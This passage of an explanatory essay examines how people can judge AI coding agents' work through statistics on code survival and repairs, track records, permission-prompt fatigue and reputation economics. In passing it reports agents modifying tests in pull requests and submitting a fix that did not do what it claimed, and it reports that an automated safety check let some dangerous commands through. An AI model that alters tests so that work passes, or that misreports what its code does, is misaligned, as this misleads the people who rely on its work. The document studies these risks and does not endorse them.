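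The result for Devin, which Cognition presents as an autonomous engineer, depended on how the researchers analyzed the data. They reported that developers changed Devin's lines sooner than human lines in 15 of the 22 cross-repository analyses when they treated each line as independent evidence, but in only 3 when they clustered the errors by repository.

Treating lines of code as independent means assuming that whether one line is kept or deleted is unrelated to what happens to the next. In practice, lines in the same repository are often kept or deleted together. A developer who replaces an old module may delete five thousand lines in an afternoon, and an analysis that counts this one decision as five thousand separate events will report far too small a margin of error. Clustering corrects for this by accounting for the correlation between lines in the same repository when calculating the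 margin of error.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how large the correction can be:

effective number of lines = actual number ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of lines in each repository, and *ρ* measures how similar the outcomes are for lines in the same repository, from 0 (no more alike than lines from different repositories) to 1 (identical). With 100 repositories of 1,000 lines each and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the 100,000 lines carry about as much information as 991 independent ones. The true margin of error is therefore about ten times what it would be if the lines were independent.

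In the data of Rahman and colleagues, about 205,000 of the lines were in files that developers had copied from elsewhere or that a tool had generated. Human pull requests contained 96% of these lines, most of them in a single file. In the earlier study, including such lines raised the share of human code that developers had changed from 30.1% to 50.3%. A single file could therefore make human code look much less durable than it was.

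Randomly shuffling the authorship labels produced at least as many results against Devin as the 3 that remained. Comparisons within the same repository, which account for some projects rewriting all their code faster than others, never detected a difference. This doesn't prove that Devin's code lasts as long as human code, because with so few independent groups the analyses could miss a moderate difference. The results were more consistent for agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot. Their lines tended to last longer than human lines, and in more of the analyses than chance would explain, though this may be partly due to the supervision.

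All this code entered the projects before August 2025, so it came from agents that are now well out of date. The statistical lesson still applies to a principal with a single project. If one redesign removed most of the code his agent wrote last spring, that counts as one event, no matter how many lines were removed.

### Why developers changed it

Even with a perfect count of changed lines, the principal can't judge quality without knowing how much of the rework was repair. Developers change code to fix it, but also to extend features that users like. A line may survive because it is good, because nobody uses it, or because the code around it is so tangled that nobody dares to touch it.

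Xia and Miller followed every line added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. According to Rahman and colleagues, Xia and Miller compared code within repositories and clustered their standard errors. At any given moment, a line written by an agent was 11% more likely to disappear than one written by a person, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the rate of changes that fix a defect was 49% higher for agents' code.

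Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found something similar with a different method. They looked for fixes to the same file within 30 days of a merge, and checked that each follow-up change was a fix. The odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high after an agent's pull request as after a person's.

Xia and Miller's result depends on the automated method used to identify repairs. They mostly applied keyword rules to developers' descriptions of changes and used a language model for unclear cases. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's study design to their own data, they also found no significant difference in survival, but whether they found that agents' code needed more repairs depended on how they identified repairs. Language models agreed with human readers about as well as two humans agree with each other, while keyword rules did much worse.

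Keyword matching caused a serious error in their earlier study. One version of its rules treated the letters "auth" as a sign of preventive maintenance, but those letters also occur in "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their descriptions. The rules classed 29.7% of the changes to agents' code as preventive, compared with 18.8% for human code, and much of that gap came from the "Co-authored-by" line. A principal who asks for a dashboard of "bug fixes by author" may get a number produced by similar keyword matching.

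The evidence that agents' code needs extra repairs is suggestive, and it is stronger than the evidence that their code gets replaced sooner. A principal who wants to use rework as a signal will learn more by asking an engineer why the ten largest rewrites happened than by counting rewritten lines.

### More code and finished work

A principal can check whether more projects get finished instead of assessing individual lines of code. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using Jellyfish data on 718 firms. The August version covers about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and entries in Jira, a program where teams list tasks and mark them as resolved.

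Chen and Stratton compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Suppose one firm adopts a coding agent in January and another in July. If the first firm's output grows by 30% over the spring and the second firm's by 10%, Chen and Stratton would attribute the extra 20 percentage points to the agent. This is valid only if the two firms would otherwise have grown at the same rate. They argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay adoption by different amounts for reasons unrelated to growth.

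After firms adopted agents, lines of code added rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but Chen and Stratton detected no increase in finished work. They measured it by resolved Jira issues, which usually represent single tasks, and resolved epics, which represent whole features or projects. Both estimates were slightly positive but compatible with no change, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Because tasks might have become bigger, hiding an increase in output, the researchers also predicted how long each one would take an engineer and found no change in the average.

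Code review seems to have held up most of the missing output. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes the same version's finding that pull requests took 49% longer to go from submission to merge. The share of pull requests for which reviewers demanded changes nearly doubled.

A revision in November changed the main result. Woodruff (2026) describes the new version, which has data up to August 2026, in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

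| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No detectable rise, at most 12% | +13.7%, borderline |

The later estimate for resolved issues is just above the earlier ceiling. Five more months of data, better agents and a different set of firms could each explain the difference. Delay may also contribute, since a company needs time to turn faster coding into finished projects. In both versions, finished work grew much less than code, if it grew at all. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not. The amount of code an agent produces is therefore a poor guide to what the principal will get from it.

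Chen and Stratton's study is observational, so it cannot exclude every other explanation. Nobody randomly assigned firms to adopt agents, and a firm might adopt them in the same month it hires a new head of engineering. The sample includes only Jellyfish's customers, and Woodruff suspects that companies that pay for such analytics are more disciplined than most. A resolved issue also shows only that someone considered the task done.

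The November version adds the finding that bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents. The estimate was a slight decrease. Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams using AI approve code without really reading it and so ship more faults. He withdrew both claims for these firms, though he noted that the data contain no outages.

The steady number of bug reports reflects the reviewers' work as well as the agents'. Reviewers at these firms spent longer on each change and sent far more changes back, so users saw only code that had passed this review. A principal who merges his own agent's work unread therefore cannot assume he will get the same result.

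### Silence

Delay and attribution matter only once a fault has caused some trouble. A security hole may cause none for years. In that case the principal has almost no chance of ever noticing it, and waiting longer hardly helps.

In October 2026, for example, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws (*PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, The Next Web, 2026). Many web pages had loaded correctly on the affected software. Security researchers found the flaws through audits that used AI models from OpenAI and Google.

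Flaws that cause no visible failures can go unnoticed for years, even in widely used software. Heartbleed, a hole in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read a server's memory, was present in released versions for just over two years before researchers disclosed it in April 2014. Few principals own a program that gets nearly as much use or expert attention as OpenSSL, so a year without incidents is very weak evidence that, for example, an internal billing tool is secure.

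A period without incidents can also end abruptly. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily restricted access to their sites during the PHP emergency, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the fixes came out, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, though SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation. Small programs used to be partly protected because few attackers would bother to study them. As AI makes studying them easier, an incident-free past becomes a worse guide to a program's future, even if its code stays the same.

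### Judging a decision by its result

People tend to judge decisions too much by their outcomes. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) by giving students descriptions of decisions that other people had made under uncertainty, together with the results. In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it.

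Baron and Hershey had students judge a physician's decision about a patient. Some descriptions said that the man survived and others that he died. The physician had known the same facts either way, so the decision was equally good in both cases. The students still rated the thinking behind such decisions as better when the result was good. Those who were asked agreed that they should not take results into account, but they did so anyway.

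A deployment can go well even when the decision behind it was bad. Suppose a principal merges an unread change to a payment system. Reading it would have taken two hours and caught any fault. There is a 5% chance that the change contains a fault that will take 200 hours to fix, so skipping the reading saves two hours but adds an average of ten hours of repair work. This is a bad decision, but 19 times out of 20 nothing goes wrong. The principal then looks efficient and a colleague who insisted on reading her own changes looks slow, which gives the team a reason to copy the principal instead of the colleague.

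Results still deserve some weight. Baron and Hershey's students knew the risk of the operation, but a principal is usually unsure how risky his agent's work is and can learn something about that from results. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that such changes fail 2% of the time or 20% of the time. One deployment without a failure should raise his confidence in the lower figure from 50% to 55%, whereas one failure should reduce it from 50% to 9%. A single success therefore justifies very little extra trust, while a single failure is a good reason to check the agent's work more closely, provided that the agent's change caused it.

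As a precaution, the principal can write down before each important release how likely trouble seems and why. He can then judge the decision by what he knew at the time. If an outage follows, the note may also show that a colleague made a reasonable choice and was unlucky.

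## Track record: what past successes say about the next job

A track record is a principal's own tally of how an author's past jobs turned out. One successful release is very weak evidence about the author, but a hundred in a row should be stronger. Willison relies on a track record when he leaves routine code unread, because he has watched agents get that kind of code right many times. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of jobs, whether the principal would have noticed a failure, and whether the next job is like the earlier ones.

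### What a hundred clean jobs prove

Suppose an agent has finished 100 jobs and the principal knows that none of them failed. Call the agent's long-run failure rate *p*. If the jobs are independent, the chance of 100 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. This is 37% for an agent that fails on 1% of jobs, 13% for one that fails on 2%, and 0.6% for one that fails on 5%. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

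(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05

1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.9705

*p* ≈ 0.0295, or about 3%

For any long run of *n* jobs, the same steps give the 3/*n* rule used earlier for invoices, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed to have had no deaths or even complications in their keyhole operations. A surgeon who has never cut a bile duct by mistake in 100 operations could still have a 3% risk of doing so in the next one.

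The calculation assumes that the principal notices every failure. If he notices a given defect only with probability *d*, a job goes visibly wrong with probability *d* × *p*, and a clean record limits only this product. For a principal who would notice one defect in ten:

0.1 × *p* ≈ 0.0295

*p* ≈ 0.295, or about 30%

So the same hundred jobs are compatible with an agent that gets almost a third of them wrong. The table gives the upper bound for other combinations.

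| Jobs without a noticed failure | He notices every defect | He notices half | He notices 1 in 10 | He notices 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% | 95% | No bound |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 30% | No bound |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 10% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3.0% | 30% |

"No bound" means that the record cannot rule out any failure rate, even 100%. If the principal notices only one in a hundred security holes, an agent that leaves a hole in every job still has a 37% chance of finishing 100 jobs without the principal noticing one. Problems also take time to detect, as the delay between a change and its failure showed, so jobs from the past few weeks should count for less than older ones.

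### The next hundred jobs

An upper bound is not a forecast. To work out how likely the next jobs are to succeed, the principal also needs a prior for the failure rate. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely at the start. The chance of *n* clean jobs is then the average of (1 − *p*)^*n* over all these rates:

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

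This gives a chance of 1/101 for 100 clean jobs and 1/201 for 200. Once the first 100 have come out clean, the chance that the next 100 do too is therefore:

(1/201) ÷ (1/101) = 101/201 ≈ 50%

The same method gives a 101/102 chance, or 99%, that the next job will succeed, but only an even chance that all of the next hundred will.

Suppose again that he notices only one defect in ten. The chance that the next 100 jobs will all look clean is still about 50%, but the chance that they will all be free of defects is only about 9%. If they do all look clean, he won't be able to tell whether they are. If he notices only one defect in a hundred, 100 jobs in which he notices nothing should barely change his estimate. Under a uniform prior, the share of jobs he expects to have the defect falls only from 50% to 42%.

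Other priors look as neutral as the uniform prior but give different answers. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians often use, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, and under it the chance of another 100 clean jobs is 71%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* discusses this disagreement and recommends using whatever relevant knowledge one has instead of claiming ignorance. It also warns that cautious figures can backfire when they go into later decisions. For example, suppose that reading a change takes an hour and that a failure wastes 50 hours. A principal who treats the 3% upper bound as his best estimate expects to lose an hour and a half by not reading, so he reads everything. His best estimate under the uniform prior is about 1%, which makes the expected loss only half an hour, so he would do better to spend the reading time on a riskier change.

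### Rare and severe failures

Some failures are so serious that a rate of one in a thousand is too high. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what could justify confidence in software that can fail this seriously. The most often quoted requirement, for civil airliner systems, was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation.

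Their calculation uses hours instead of jobs. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a program which has run for *t*₀ hours without failing will run for another *t* hours is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half, as it was for the second hundred jobs. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still need 114 years.

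Finding and fixing faults during testing does not get around the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give the test history of a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After the 130th it was 70 times, so each improvement took proportionally more testing than the last. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and each of those that remain causes failures very rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A principal running one copy will almost certainly never encounter a particular fault like that, but a million people running the program all day would together encounter it about 200 times a year.

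The same limit applies to an agent's jobs. Suppose one job in 2,000 contains a mistake that wipes out the customer database, at a loss of $2 million. The expected cost is $1,000 per job, which probably exceeds the value of many of the jobs. Yet the agent has a 95% chance of completing 100 jobs without making the mistake. An agent that never makes it is certain to have the same clean record, so the record favours the safe agent by a likelihood ratio of only 1.05. To bring the upper bound on the rate of this mistake down to one in 2,000, the principal would need about 6,000 clean jobs. At 20 a week, that takes almost six years.

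Extremely reliable software does exist, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that people know this after the fact, from the long operation of very many copies. A strong prior could fill the gap if it had a sound basis. In 1993 they looked for one in the record of the development method, in mathematical proofs and in combinations of different kinds of evidence, and found that each helped somewhat but none came close to the levels required. Agents have since made proofs about software much easier to produce, but a proof is evidence about the code itself, which is different from inferring its quality from the author's earlier jobs.

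Their more practical suggestion is to design systems that don't need such reliable software. British guidelines for nuclear power stations, for instance, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. A principal can similarly keep backups that the agent has no permission to delete. This limits the damage from the one-in-2,000 mistake even if he doesn't know how rare it is.

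### Similar jobs, the same author, independent failures

All these figures depend on three assumptions: the next job resembles the earlier ones, the author has not changed, and one failure does not make another more likely. Each assumption is less safe when the author is an AI agent.

A good record encourages the principal to hand over harder work, which makes the record less relevant. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of easy jobs and 20% of hard ones. After 100 easy jobs without a failure, the principal gives it ten hard ones. If he assumes the failure rate is the same for both, the uniform prior gives a 9% chance of at least one failure in those ten, when the true chance is 89%.

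A principal could keep separate tallies for different kinds of job, but would have to decide which jobs belong together. Littlewood and Strigini saw no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are. They asked whether building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to building one that carries the pilot's commands electronically, and left the question open. This grouping is even harder for a principal who can't read code. A new form field may look like the last five but be the first to store medical information.

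The agent that writes the software changes whenever its developer updates the model, often under the same product name. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar difficulty with repairs to a program. A repair may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be than the old one, so the earlier record counts as evidence again only after the repaired program has itself run for a long time. The Bell system's telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until 15 January 1990, when a software update that AT&T had installed the month before caused a large outage.

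A new model is usually better than the old one, so discarding the whole record would be excessive. The principal might count each job by the old model as 0.3 of a job by the new one. His 100 clean jobs then count as 30, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3% to 9.5%. But he can't tell from the record whether 0.3 is right, and a model that improved on average may have become worse at the particular task he uses it for.

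Failures also tend to cluster. An agent that misunderstands how a company calculates tax will probably make the same mistake every time the subject comes up. In an extreme case, 100 jobs are split evenly among ten kinds, and the agent gets each kind either always right or always wrong. The record then contains only ten independent trials. The upper bound on the share of kinds the agent gets wrong is 26%, so the principal has little reason to be confident about an eleventh kind.

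### What maintainers do with an agent's record

*Merged, Not Measured*, a study of open-source projects, shows how closely acceptance can follow an agent's history. The fixes that Qi and colleagues re-ran, described earlier, came from this study's larger collection. From 71,677 pull requests that six coding agents had opened by October 2025, the researchers identified 1,262 that fixed a performance problem, such as slow or wasteful code, in 582 repositories. Maintainers or the agents' own users had decided on 1,105 of these, merging 57%. For each fix, the researchers counted how many of the same agent's pull requests the repository had already merged.

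| The agent's record in the repository | Share of new fixes merged |
|---|---|
| No earlier pull requests | 37% |
| Earlier pull requests, none merged | 31% |
| 1–4 merged | 51% |
| 5–19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |

How often a repository had merged earlier pull requests from any agent mattered even more. Repositories that had merged at most 40% of them accepted 33% of the new fixes, while those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%.

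The agent's merged and rejected fixes addressed much the same kinds of inefficiency. The agent had changed tests in 35% of the merged fixes and 37% of the rejected ones. Measurements showing that a fix worked did not seem to help fixes get merged either, since 15% of the merged fixes included one, compared with 20% of the rejected ones. Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of rejections and gave no reason in 61%.

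Two proposed changes to crewAI, a framework for building AI agents, come close to a natural experiment. Devin, an AI agent, proposed deleting two lines that it said duplicated information sent to a model. A review written by AI agents appeared two minutes later, but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. Because the code was the same, its quality cannot explain the different outcomes, though reviewers may have been busier when Devin proposed the change.

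Open-source maintainers have long judged work partly by its author. Qi and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Tsay and colleagues examined 659,501 pull requests and found that an author's earlier dealings with a project raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did.

The pattern in the table could have an innocent explanation. Maintainers who have merged 20 of an agent's changes have seen how they turned out, and may have learned that the agent works well in their repository or which jobs to give it. Projects where it did badly would have stopped using it before building up a long record.

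Some of the evidence supports this reading. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones, which suggests that maintainers preferred fixes that replaced code to fixes that added new mechanisms. The difference also appeared within the same repository and for the same agent. The researchers then showed a Claude Opus model 40 pairs of fixes without their outcomes. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. The model chose the merged fix in 33 pairs, so a careful reader could usually find a reason in the code to prefer it. However, some merged fixes may have improved during review, and the model may have seen these public pull requests in its training.

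But the pattern could also arise without any learning. If one repository merges everything an agent submits and another merges nothing, the first will have a long record and a 100% acceptance rate, while the second will have no record and a rate of zero, even if the fixes are equally good. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their count mixes success with how active a repository is and how much it uses the agent.

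People who ran Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually merged the agent's work themselves, so the record partly reflects their own merging habits. They merged 306 such fixes, 209 of them within an hour, and 97% of these quick merges have no human comment. In one case, the owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying sound waves, merged a 19-line Codex fix in four minutes. The fix was supposed to store calculated data so that zooming would not recalculate it. The code checked whether the stored data was still current but never recorded which audio it belonged to, so the program still recalculated the data every time it drew a recording.

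The study is good evidence that acceptance correlates with an agent's history, but it doesn't show how far that history justifies trust. That depends on whether merged fixes work more often in repositories where the agent has a long record, and the researchers re-ran too few to tell (30, of which 18 worked). The failure rate may be lower in general, because they had to choose fixes they could rebuild and time in isolation, which favoured small ones whose gains easily disappear. All the agents in the study are also at least a year old.

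### How users' habits change

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action, such as editing a file or running a command, unless the user switched on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

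Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and similar to how a manager treats an employee who has settled in. But the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruptions like these address problems the user can see while the agent works, so they are weak evidence that users look for hidden faults.

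The figures may exaggerate how much individuals change. People who reach 750 sessions are heavy users who may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Some of the rise may also come from people gradually discovering the setting. Someone who approves every action automatically can still read all the code at the end, so the data measure supervision during the work more than acceptance of the result.

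Still, people gave the least supervision to some of the tasks for which past successes are least informative. In software that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may submit a disproportionate share of complex tasks.

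Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct measurement of attention. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to use the agent in a test environment and, at some point in each session, replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

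It is reasonable to pay somewhat less attention after a run of harmless requests, since each one is evidence that the next will be harmless too. But by the earlier formula, 50 harmless requests only rule out a danger rate above about 6%, and one bad command can delete a company's data.

The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so they may have been more careless. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in normal use, but this doesn't show carelessness by itself, because nearly all the requests may have been safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they evidently can still say no when a decision looks worth their time. Willison agreed that constant requests wear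 people out, but noted that the automated check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" for a process in which an organisation gradually accepts departures from its own safety standards. She developed it in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, rubber seals meant to keep hot gas from escaping between the sections of the booster rockets.

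According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan found in the archives that NASA staff had consistently followed a clear procedure for deciding whether to fly, though she had expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules. Engineers could not observe the O-rings during a flight, so they examined the damage after the shuttle came back, worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it. Because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. In Vaughan's words, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, engineers and managers had defined the situation in a way that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong".

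The shuttle had completed 24 flights before that launch without losing a crew. By the formula for clean jobs, 24 successes rule out only loss rates above about 12%. The shuttle program lost 2 of its 135 flights, and at that rate the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 70%. The 25th launch was also unlike the earlier ones. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had used data from previous flights to advise against launching below 53°F (12°C), and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F (2°C). Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA.

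Willison sees an element of the same process in his own work. Each time a model writes correct code without close supervision, he runs a greater risk of trusting it at the wrong moment later. The parallel is only partial, because NASA's engineers saw damaged seals, whereas Willison describes code that turned out to be correct. If he would have noticed the failures, relying on the agent more for the same kind of job is ordinary learning from experience. It becomes normalisation of deviance when the principal takes the lack of bad outcomes so far as a reason to drop a check he still believes is necessary, or when he counts a near miss, such as a bug that a colleague caught by luck, as a success.

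A principal who stops reading the code also loses his best means of discovering that he was wrong to stop. Suppose he would notice 90% of defects by reading and 10% otherwise. If he reads the first 50 jobs and finds no defect, the upper bound on the defect rate is 6.5%. If he reads the next 50 and again finds none, the bound falls to 3.3%. If he instead merges the second 50 unread and hears of no problem, it falls only to 5.8%. His tally shows 100 jobs without a failure in both cases, so he should record which ones he read.

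## Reputation: what the author stands to lose

A track record helps a principal predict how an author's next job will turn out. If other customers know about it, it also gives the author a reason to do that job well. A reputation is a favorable belief about an author that many customers share and that bad work can damage. A contractor who depends on his reputation for business may take care over a job even if he doubts that the client can judge the result, because other customers might learn that he did it badly. The strength of this incentive depends on how much he would save by skimping, how much business he could lose and how likely anyone is to find out.

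### When skimping does not pay

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. They also assumed that when a firm cheats one customer, all the others hear of it and stop buying any of the firm's products whose quality they can't check beforehand.

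Even when customers are this well informed, a firm that sells at cost will cheat, because it earns nothing on future sales and so loses nothing when they leave. It has something to lose only if its price is far enough above cost to bring in a steady profit. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" that customers pay for good work. Similarly, Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than other workers of equal skill because customers had to trust them with precious metal.

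The argument is easy to put into numbers for a software contractor. Suppose he earns a profit *π* on each job and expects a steady series of jobs. He values a profit that comes one job later at only a fraction *δ* of the same profit now, partly because the work might dry up anyway. All his future jobs together are then worth:

*δπ* + *δ*²*π* + *δ*³*π* + … = *δπ*/(1 − *δ*)

By skimping on the current job he saves *s*. With probability *d* the customers find out, and he loses all future work. Skimping does not pay if the saving is no larger than the expected loss:

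*s* ≤ *d* × *δπ*/(1 − *δ*)

With *π* = 10 and *δ* = 0.9, the future jobs are worth 90. If skimping saves 20, the chance of detection has to be at least 20/90, or about 22%, to deter him. The threshold is the same if he plans to skimp on every job, since he faces the same choice each time.

The contractor also has to expect future jobs. Klein and Leffler point out that the incentive disappears if everyone knows which job will be the last. He will skimp on that job because nothing follows it, so customers won't pay a premium for it. He then has no premium to protect on the job before, so he will skimp on that one too, and so on back to the first. If nobody knows which job will be the last, the threat of losing future work can still deter him from skimping.

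### Why hidden quality gets the least protection

A contractor's incentives vary greatly between parts of the same job. The detection probabilities in this table are invented, but their order should be about right for a client who does not read code.

| What the contractor neglects | Chance that customers find out | Largest saving that his reputation outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| A feature the client asked for | 90% | 81 |
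| Correct results on unusual inputs | 30% | 27 |
| Code that is easy to change | 5% | 4.5 |
| Security | 1% | 0.9 |

A contractor who could save 20 by skipping the security work would skip it but still build the features well. Reputation therefore works best for qualities the client could have checked by using the program, and worst for security and technical debt.

Delay further weakens the deterrent effect of reputation. If a fault comes to light ten jobs later than in the first calculation, the lost business is worth only 31 to the contractor when he decides whether to skimp, and the probability of detection needed to deter him rises from 22% to 64%. With a delay of 15 jobs, the lost business is worth less than 20, so he would skimp even if he were certain that customers would eventually find out.

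Customers could in principle pay more to make up for poor detection. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large the premium must be. In the simplest case it equals the interest rate per period times the amount a seller could save by cutting quality to the minimum. An earlier version of the paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), extends this to attributes that customers may fail to detect even after buying, such as safety features. If they observe the true quality with probability *d*, the premium becomes:

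premium = (interest rate ÷ *d*) × (cost of good work − cost of minimum work)

Suppose good work costs 100, minimum work costs 60 and the interest rate is 10% per job. If customers always discover the quality afterwards, a premium of 4 is enough to deter the supplier from doing minimum work. If they discover it one time in ten, the premium has to be 40, and if one time in a hundred, 400. Few customers would pay 500 for work that costs 100 when they will rarely find out whether they got it. In Klein and Leffler's model, when the premium exceeds what the better quality is worth to customers, nobody supplies it.

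### Reputation in the Indian software industry

Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, looked for the effects of reputation in software contracts. They collected data on 230 custom software projects by 125 Indian firms. Olken (2008) explains in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1* that nobody knows how difficult such a project is until work begins. When it runs over budget, each side can blame the other, so a contract gives only limited protection.

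If the client and the firm agree a fixed price in advance, the firm pays for any overruns. But the firm then bears all the risk, and the client can demand changes without paying for them. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for the hours and materials used. Firms prefer this, but the client has to trust them not to waste time. Banerjee and Duflo therefore expected time-and-materials contracts to be more common among older firms, firms working for a client they had served before, and firms working for their own parent company.

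The contracts varied with reputation, even after the researchers controlled for differences between projects, clients and firms. Young firms were more likely to work at a fixed price and tended to bear a larger share of overruns. Firms tended to bear less when the client was a repeat client or a parent company. These shares include what the two sides renegotiated after a project went over budget, so a firm's reputation affected the final bill as well as the original contract.

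However, the overruns themselves did not differ detectably between young and old firms, or between new and repeat clients. The data therefore show that reputation affects the terms on which clients buy software, but not whether it improves the work. They include no measure of security or technical debt. Overruns are among the easiest failures to notice because they appear on the bill.

The data in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting* also cannot separate two ways a reputation might work. A client may give an old firm better terms because the firm has more business to lose, or because incompetent firms seldom survive long enough to become old. Banerjee and Duflo had to infer reputation from characteristics such as age, and older firms also tend to have more experience. The paper relies on information from the software firms' own chief executives, senior staff and project managers,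 who had an interest in how they described an overrun.

### Ratings that drift upward

A contractor loses future work only if a dissatisfied client tells others. Online marketplaces encourage this by asking each client for a public rating. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online labour market where clients hire freelancers for programming, design and other remote work. Over six years, the share of freelancers who received the top five-star rating rose from 33% to 85%.

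Better freelancers could explain some of this, so the researchers looked for a second measure of how satisfied clients were. For ten months, the platform also asked clients for a private rating that neither the freelancer nor future clients would see. Private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the clients who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% gave at least four stars in public.

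To cover the whole six years, Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the written comment. A comment that once went with four stars might later go with five, and the gap between predicted and actual ratings measures this drift. They attribute more than half of the rise in ratings to clients lowering their standards.

 

Clients told the platform that they feared retaliation or did not want to harm the freelancer. As five stars became normal, a four-star rating became more damaging, and clients grew more reluctant to give one. The platform later began showing average private ratings to future clients. Private ratings immediately started to rise, although the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Filippas and colleagues found rising average ratings in all five online marketplaces they examined.

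An inflated rating carries little information. Suppose 70% of jobs are good and 85% receive five stars. Even if every good job gets five stars, a five-star rating raises the probability that a job is good only to 70/85, or 82%. Inflation also weakens the incentive to do good work, because a contractor who skimps and annoys his client may still get a good rating. If only half of the clients who notice a fault report it, the effective chance of detection is halved.

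Better questions may slow rating inflation. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) describes a test of new rating questions on the same platform, with no discernible inflation during the test. Clients who hired very often became more generous, though, by perhaps a full point after 100 ratings. Ratings of coding agents might stay more candid than ratings of people, since users don't have to worry about hurt feelings or retaliation, but they would still reflect only what users noticed.

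### Whether a coding agent has a reputation to lose

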